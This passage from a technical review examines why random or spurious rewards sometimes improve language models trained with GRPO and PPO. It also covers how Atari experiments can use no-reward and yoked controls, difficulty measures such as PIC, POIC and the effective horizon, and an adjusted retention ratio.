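GRPO and PPO depart from this average because they use clipping, which limits the benefit of changing the probability of a token (a word or part of a word) too far in one round of training. With the usual limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 has bounds of 0.4 and 0.6. Under random rewards, clipping pushes the probability up if it falls below the lower bound and down if it rises above the upper one. A token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper bound of 1.02, which it can never reach, so clipping can only push its probability up. As a result,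 tokens that the model already gave a high probability tend to become even more likely.

When Shao and colleagues prevented clipping in three ways, random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain, although scores in individual runs still rose or fell by chance. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues trained a Qwen model on random rewards and found that its performance stayed flat with two algorithms that lack this bias but changed considerably with PPO and GRPO. GRPO raised the score in one run and lowered it in another. They also tested GRPO without a language model, on a choice between two equally good options, and it drifted towards whichever option was more likely at the start.

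Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute the clipping explanation. In their experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the ordinary training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. That ratio does not rule out the clipping explanation, because the ordinary signal averages out under random rewards, while a small bias in one direction can accumulate.

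They also question whether memorisation is necessary. A Llama model that had learned from a stronger reasoning model rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of training on random rewards without clipping, before its training collapsed. It also improved with clipping. A smaller Qwen model that may have seen the test did not improve similarly. But the improved Llama model is a poor test of the memorisation explanation, because both the model it was built from and its teacher show signs of having seen MATH-500.

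Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards help a model more if it is already strong. If n of a model's G responses are correct, true rewards would give the correct responses a combined push of n(G − n)/G, before dividing by the standard deviation. Random rewards lose exactly that much on average. With 16 responses, the loss is 4 if eight are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. This explains why training is less erratic for strong models, but not why they improve, because random rewards leave no average push towards correct answers. The loss is also 1.75 for a weak model with only two correct responses out of 16.

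*Mirage or Method?* also finds that the starting model matters, and attributes the disagreements to whether a model already does well on a task when given several attempts.

### Gains on newly generated problems

The most recent evidence comes from *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which used versions of an OLMo-2 model saved at different points in its original training. It tested them on newly generated arithmetic word problems, so the models could not have memorised the questions. The table shows average gains after 500 steps of reinforcement learning.

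| Version of the model | Starting accuracy | Gain from true rewards | Gain from random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of general training on mostly web text | 2.5% | 79.5 points | 4.3 points |
| Shortly after the switch to selected, task-focused text | 13.5% | Large | 26.8 points |

Random rewards could therefore work without memorised answers, but not reliably. Four of the eight runs in the second row produced most of the gain, ending between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across 12 versions from this later stage, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points in only three versions.

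To separate the effect of response quality from that of the model being trained, Mao and colleagues trained both versions on the same responses with the same random rewards. The later version gained more regardless of which version had written the responses. It gained 4.5 points against the earlier version's 0.6 in one case, and 13.7 against 2.9 in the other. Something about the later model, beyond the number of correct answers it produced, made it more responsive to training.

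In another test, the researchers replaced the mathematics problems with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no evaluation was above 23%. Apparently, the instruction alone brought out mathematical behaviour, which random updates sometimes strengthened. The 68.5% shows only what was possible, because the researchers needed the correct answers to identify the best run.

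*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on noisy rewards for language models, considers the cause of these gains an open question, since the studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings. The explanations are also compatible, because clipping or chance could change the model, and what it had learned in pretraining, including code, general skill or memorised answers, could determine whether the change helped. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends including random or other spurious rewards as a control and testing several model families.

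### What carries over to Atari

Atari experiments also need a no-reward control, and each game needs its own. Hopper and halfcheetah responded differently to the same wrong rewards, as did Qwen and Llama, so a control in Breakout cannot show how much the score matters in Seaquest.

In the offline experiments, the dataset makes good behaviour possible without the true reward, and in the language models, pretraining does. An Atari agent usually starts with random weights and no recorded play, so it has to discover good play itself. The game's dynamics and the way it ends can help, as they do in Breakout.

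The survival instinct has a partial counterpart in Atari. A pessimistic offline agent avoids unfamiliar situations because it assigns them a low value, and an Atari agent with a survival bonus avoids dying for a similar reason. Li and colleagues write that agents that learn by acting lack the robustness of offline agents, but in games like Breakout, episode endings may provide some of that robustness.

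Negated rewards worked for some offline agents because the data contained few bad ways to behave, but an Atari agent can try anything. If scoring points lowers its reward, it can learn to stop scoring, as the Seaquest agent in the experiments by Wang and colleagues seems to have done at 70% noise. Li and colleagues also did not test datasets of screen images, so their results do not show whether an offline agent could learn an Atari game from recordings with wrong rewards.

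The language-model results carry over less well to Atari. A new Atari network has no skills for random updates to bring out, though an agent such as VISR might, since it learns many behaviours before it receives the score. The bias from clipping could also affect ordinary Atari agents, since PPO uses clipping too. But strengthening an untrained agent's early preferences would more likely teach it to keep pressing one button than to follow a ball. Pressing one button might be enough to score well in Freeway, but Breakout requires following the ball.

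The same uninformative reward can also have different effects in different settings. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so a constant reward gives every response an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing from it. Shao and colleagues confirmed this with a reward that was always zero. In an Atari game where the agent can see when an episode ends, a positive constant reward at each step acts as a survival bonus, and so do random rewards of 0 and 1. A survival bonus can't explain the language models' gains, because each response receives only one reward, regardless of length.

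## Measuring how much a game's reward matters

A no-reward control requires at least one extra training run per game, and usually several. Predicting from the game itself whether an agent needs the reward would take less compute. Researchers have proposed several measures of task difficulty that require little or no training, and some look suited to making this prediction.

### Random weight guessing

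The simplest method is to fill a neural network with random weights and let it play. Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020) did this for five small control tasks in *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*. For each of three network designs, they drew 10,000 sets of weights, played 20 episodes with each set, and examined the spread of the average scores. A task is easy if many random networks score well, but if nearly all get the same low score, a learning algorithm has little to learn from at first.

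In CartPole, over 3% of guesses with the simplest networks solved the task, meaning they kept the pole up for more than 195 of the 200 steps on average. In MountainCar, where a car with a weak engine has to get out of a valley, most networks got the lowest possible score, −200. The result also depended on the network design. The tenth-best of 10,000 networks scored between −144 and −149 in MountainCar, but only −200 when the researchers gave each unit a constant extra input.

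An agent that learns nothing amounts to a single draw from such a distribution, so its expected score is the average rather than the top, and it would probably fail at CartPole. The 3% are useful only to someone who can use the score to pick them out.

*Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017) uses random actions instead of random networks and calculates the entropy of the returns, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each return. Entropy is zero if every episode gives the same return and rises as returns become more varied. It is low in Montezuma's Revenge, where random play almost always earns nothing. Moerland and colleagues warn that a few easy early points also raise the entropy, which can make a hard game look easy.

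### Policy information capacity

Returns can also vary by luck, whatever the policy. Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Information Capacity*, subtract this part:

I(Θ;R) = H(R) − H(R|Θ)

Policy information capacity (PIC) measures how much knowing the network helps to predict the score. It is the mutual information between Θ, the network's randomly drawn weights, and R, the return of an episode, and it equals H(R) − H(R|Θ). H(R) is the entropy of the returns over all networks and episodes, and H(R|Θ) is the average entropy that remains once the network is known.

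Suppose there are only two policies, A and B, each drawn half the time, and every episode scores either 0 or 10. With base-2 logarithms, the entropies are in bits:

| Chance that A scores 10 | Chance that B scores 10 | Entropy of all returns | Entropy once the policy is known | PIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10% | 90% | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The returns are equally spread out in all three rows, but the choice of policy matters only in the top two.

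PIC does not depend on which returns are good. Multiplying every score by −1 leaves it unchanged, so a true reward and its negation have the same PIC. Furuta and colleagues therefore also define a policy-optimal version, POIC. It labels each episode as optimal with probability

exp((r − r_max) / η)

where r is the episode's return, r_max is the best possible return and η is a setting called the temperature. POIC is the mutual information between the weights and this yes-or-no label. With r_max = 10 and η = 5, an episode that scores 10 always counts as optimal and one that scores 0 does so 14% of the time. POIC is then 0.70 bits in the top row of the table, and it approaches 1 bit as η shrinks. Furuta and colleagues use whichever η gives the highest POIC.

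They tested both measures on 12 control tasks, using 56,000 random networks with 1,000 episodes each. They measured each task's difficulty by averaging the normalised scores of many learning algorithms on it. POIC's correlation with these averages was 0.807, compared with 0.372 for the variance of returns and −0.349 for their entropy. PIC did less well than POIC. With only 12 tasks, the true correlation for POIC could plausibly be between about 0.4 and 0.95.

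A second measure, based on how well random networks scored, correlated with the first at only 0.139, so how easily random guessing solved a task was a poor predictor of how easily algorithms learned it. The researchers left Atari, which involves screen images and larger networks, to future work.

### Robot arms that PIC and POIC rank wrongly

*Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks* (Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra, 2026) tested both measures on tasks whose order of difficulty was already known. In each task, a simulated robot arm has to reach a target. An arm with two links is harder to control than an arm with one, and a longer link is harder than a shorter one. The dense reward reflects the distance to the target on every step, while the sparse reward changes only when the arm reaches it. The results of agents trained on all six tasks confirmed the expected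 order. Higher values in the table should mean easier tasks.

| Arm | Reward | PIC | POIC × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One link, 1 m | Dense | 4.005 | 2.63 |
| One link, 1.65 m | Dense | 4.153 | 4.11 |
| Two links, 1.65 m in total | Dense | 4.200 | 0.73 |
| One link, 1 m | Sparse | 0.085 | 1.96 |
| One link, 1.65 m | Sparse | 0.071 | 1.20 |
| Two links, 1.65 m in total | Sparse | 0.046 | 0.95 |

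With sparse rewards, both measures rank the arms correctly by difficulty. With dense rewards, PIC reverses the order, and POIC scores the longer single link as easier than the shorter one. POIC also scores the two-link arm as easier with sparse rewards than with dense ones, although the learning algorithm could not solve the sparse version without an additional technique.

Nkhumise and colleagues suspect that random weights mostly produce mediocre policies and that the measures ignore exploration and training. They propose, among other remedies, repeating the measurement around the agent's current weights as it learns. This would make the measures depend on the learning algorithm, though they were meant to be independent of it.

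The dense PIC values may also have a simpler cause, which is error in estimating entropy. The researchers sorted returns into 100,000 bins but played only 500 episodes with each network. With natural logarithms, an entropy estimate from 500 episodes cannot exceed ln 500, or 6.2, while the estimate from all networks' five million episodes can approach ln 100,000, or 11.5. PIC could therefore come out as high as 5.3 even if the weights had no effect on the return. This error would be small for sparse returns, which take at most 51 values because an episode has 50 steps, and that fits the pattern in the table.

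### Random search on Atari

In *Deep Neuroevolution*, Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017) generated random networks with over four million weights each, tested them on 13 Atari games, and used the score to choose the best network for each game. The search used about a billion frames per game. The learning algorithm DQN used 200 million. A3C, another learning algorithm, used a billion, but its test games started from different positions.

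| Game | Random search | DQN | A3C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite | 1,164 | 797 | 191 |
| Venture | 488 | 163 | 23 |
| Skiing | −7,679 | −13,062 | −10,911 |
| Gravitar | 431 | 473 | 304 |
| Kangaroo | 1,099 | 7,259 | 94 |
| Seaquest | 503 | 5,861 | 2,355 |
| Zaxxon | 2,538 | 5,363 | 24,622 |

Random search beat DQN in three of the 13 games and A3C in six. Some of the networks it found seemed to play skillfully. In Frostbite, the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving rows of ice and then enters it. One random network did this repeatedly and scored 3,620. Its median score over 200 games with varied starts was 3,170.

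These results show that good policies can be common enough to find by chance, but not that an agent would find them without reward. The search needed the score to identify them, although this took very little information. Picking the best of 50,000 networks takes less than 16 bits, and picking the best of a million takes less than 20. In Venture, a network chosen this way beat the reward-free agents described earlier, the best of which scored 400.

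### The effective horizon

The effective horizon measures how much trial and error an agent needs when it explores at random. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, define it through a simple algorithm:

1. From the current position, try every sequence of the next k actions.
2. After each sequence, finish the episode with random actions, and repeat this m times.
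3. Find the sequence with the highest average return, commit to its first action, and start again from the next position.

With A possible actions, the effective horizon H is the smallest value of k + log_A m for which the algorithm has at least an even chance of finding the best policy. For example, with three actions, one step of lookahead (k = 1) and nine random endings per action (m = 9), H = 1 + log₃ 9 = 3. For an episode of T decisions, the algorithm needs T²A^H steps in total.

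The researchers mapped every possible state of 155 small deterministic tasks, including shortened versions of 67 Atari games. In 104 of the tasks, the best action was always the one with the highest average return when followed by random play, so one step of lookahead was enough in principle. PPO solved 77% of these tasks, but only 29% of the others. Across the tasks PPO solved, training times predicted from the effective horizon had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the actual times.

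In the first 50 decisions of Freeway, the effective horizon is at most 10.2. Trying every sequence of actions could take about 10²⁵ steps, but PPO and DQN needed fewer than 1.5 million.

The finding also holds in stochastic games. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) reports that one-step lookahead came within 5% of the best return in more than half of the same tasks with sticky actions. SQIRL, a learning algorithm built on this idea, solved 69 of the 155 tasks, compared with 96 for PPO and 76 for DQN.

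The effective horizon doesn't account for what the agent sees, which also affects difficulty. In *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL*, Conserva, Sasso and Rauber (2025) trained agents on identical tasks shown either as images or as short lists of numbers. The form of the input often mattered more than the difficulty calculated from the task's structure.

### Easy rewards and redundant rewards

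All these measures estimate how easily an agent could find policies that earn more of a given reward. They don't show whether something else in the game would lead the agent to the same policies. Freeway's low effective horizon means that its score is easy to learn from, but an agent would learn nothing from a survival bonus because the game always lasts the same time. Breakout could have an equally low effective horizon even though an agent can learn much of what the score would teach it from how its games end. Furuta and colleagues note a related limit, that their measures show only how easy the given reward is to optimise, not whether it reflects success at the task.

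In *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, Arumugam, Henderson and Bacon (2021) measure how much information an agent's actions carry about the returns that follow, given the situation. They argue that sparse rewards are not the real obstacle to learning, because adding a positive constant to every reward removes the sparsity without changing the best policy or making it easier to find.

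This argument holds if episodes have a fixed length. If the agent can die, the constant reward is a survival bonus, and any action that affects how long the agent lives carries information about the return. Suppose one of two equally likely actions misses the ball and ends the episode, and the other keeps it going. The constant reward then provides one bit of information about which action the agent took, even if the agent scores no more points.

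This suggests adapting the measures that need less compute by recording both the score and the length of each random network's games. A survival bonus steers agents toward higher scores early in training if the networks that last longest also score highest, but not if length and score are unrelated. Few random networks play well, though, so the result might not hold for skilled play.

### Training with and without the reward

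The direct test is to train the same agent on several versions of the reward, and to run each version both with the endings visible and with them hidden. The table lists what the agent could learn in each case.

| Reward | Endings visible | Endings hidden |
|---|---|---|
| True score | To score and to survive | To score, and to survive if dying delays points |
| Positive constant | To survive | Nothing |
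| Zero | Nothing | Nothing |
| Random, with an average of zero | Nothing, apart from chance drift | Nothing, apart from chance drift |
| Negated score | To avoid points, by dying if necessary | To avoid points |

Random rewards between 0 and 1 belong with the positive constant reward, because their average is positive. Hansen and colleagues tested one condition in this design, the survival bonus, on 57 games. Li and colleagues' data-bias score uses similar wrong rewards on recorded data, but doesn't include the agent trained on the true reward.

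Everything else has to stay the same, including the network, the screen input and the amount of training. Software that subtracts the average reward before training can spoil a control, because a positive constant becomes zero and the survival bonus disappears. Reporting the best score reached during training is also a problem, as it was for BYOL-Explore. Reporting the score at the end of training avoids this.

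Controls also need enough runs, because random rewards can push an agent in a different direction each time. Mao and colleagues used 16 or 32 runs for each type of training input in their language model experiments, while many of the Atari results described earlier come from three runs.

### Adjusting the retained score

The usual way to express tolerance of noise is to divide the noisy agent's score by the score with the true reward. A fairer ratio subtracts the control from both:

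adjusted retention = (noisy − control) / (true − control)

In a hypothetical game, an agent scores 1,000 with the true reward, 800 with a noisy one and 700 with a survival bonus alone. Raw retention is 80%. Adjusted retention is (800 − 700) / (1,000 − 700), or 33%, meaning the agent kept a third of what the true reward added over the survival bonus.

The result depends heavily on the choice of control. If random play in this game scores 100, using it as the control gives (800 − 100) / (1,000 − 100), or 78%, which is close to the raw figure. Subtracting the random-play score, as the human-normalised score does, therefore does not correct for what an agent can learn from survival.

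The same invented game shows what hiding the endings adds:

| Reward | Endings visible | Endings hidden | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Positive constant | 700 | 120 | 580 |
| Difference | 300 | 780 | |

Training on the score adds 780 points when the agent cannot see the endings but only 300 when it can. The agent learns largely the same behaviour from the score and the endings, so either can partly replace the other. Showing this overlap requires testing with the endings both visible and hidden, because testing only with visible endings would make the score look unimportant.

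Adjusted retention is less precise than raw retention because it depends on small differences between scores. If each of the three scores has a standard error of 30 points, the 95% interval runs from about 72% to 88% for raw retention and from about 9% to 58% for adjusted retention. The ratio also measures points rather than information, and an extra 100 points may be harder to earn near the top of the range than near the bottom.

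### Matching the control to the noise

A control should keep everything about the noisy reward except its connection with the score. In the table, r is the true reward.

| Noise | Average reward received | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros and ones flipped at a rate e below 50% | e + (1 − 2e)r | 1 with probability e on every step, otherwise 0 |
| Points won and lost swapped at a rate e, as in Pong | (1 − 2e)r | The same points swapped half the time |
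| Random numbers averaging zero added to every reward | r | The random numbers alone |
| Rewards deleted at random, with a share q remaining | qr | Zero |
| A reward predicted by a network | Depends on the network's errors | Rewards recorded in one run and replayed in another |

For flipped zeros and ones, the control agent receives on every step what the noisy agent receives on steps without points. The two runs have the same survival bonus and differ only when the agent scores. Comparing this random control with a constant reward of e, which gives the same bonus, would show whether randomness itself hurts the agent. A reward of zero would be the wrong control, because the comparison would attribute to the game's reward everything the agent learned from surviving.

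A learned reward has no simple formula, so replaying recorded rewards is safer. The second agent receives them in their original order, whatever it does. Psychologists call this a yoked control. The replay keeps the size and frequency of the rewards, and any survival bonus in their average, but the rewards no longer depend on the agent's actions.

A yoked control can mislead if uncontrollable rewards are harmful. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) deals with this by adding reference copies of a language model that do no reward learning. Copies whose rewards depended on their actions gained 3.24 points more than yoked copies in later tests. The yoked copies scored 0.56 points higher than the reference copies, with an interval that included zero, so the 3.24-point difference came mostly from the benefit of control, not from harm to the yoked copies. In Atari,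 a run with zero reward could serve as the reference. If the random-reward agent does much worse than that run, subtracting its score would exaggerate how much an agent learns from the noisy reward.

A negated reward is a poor baseline for this ratio because the control agent can learn to avoid points and score below random play. It works better as a separate check for points that agents score regardless of the reward.

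### When the control matches the true reward

If the control scores about as much as the agent trained on the true reward, the adjusted ratio is meaningless because its denominator is too small. Suppose the true reward gives 1,000 points and the control 990, again in an invented game. If the agent trained on the noisy reward scores 980, its adjusted retention is −100%, and if it scores 1,005, its adjusted retention is 150%. In such a game, the three scores are more useful than the ratio, and the game can't be used to test whether the agent tolerates noise.

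Equal scores do not prove that the reward is redundant. Both agents may have reached the maximum score, as could happen in Pong, in which case learning speed is a better comparison. The reward may also matter only at a higher level of play, as it did for Weng's Breakout program, so a control could match the true reward early in training and fall behind later.

The agent trained on the true reward may also have failed to learn from it. In Montezuma's Revenge, BYOL-Explore did far better with curiosity alone than with the score alone, but adding the score to curiosity more than doubled its result. Only the combined run shows that the score was valuable. Comparing the score-only run with a curiosity-only control would give a negative denominator and make the reward seem harmful.
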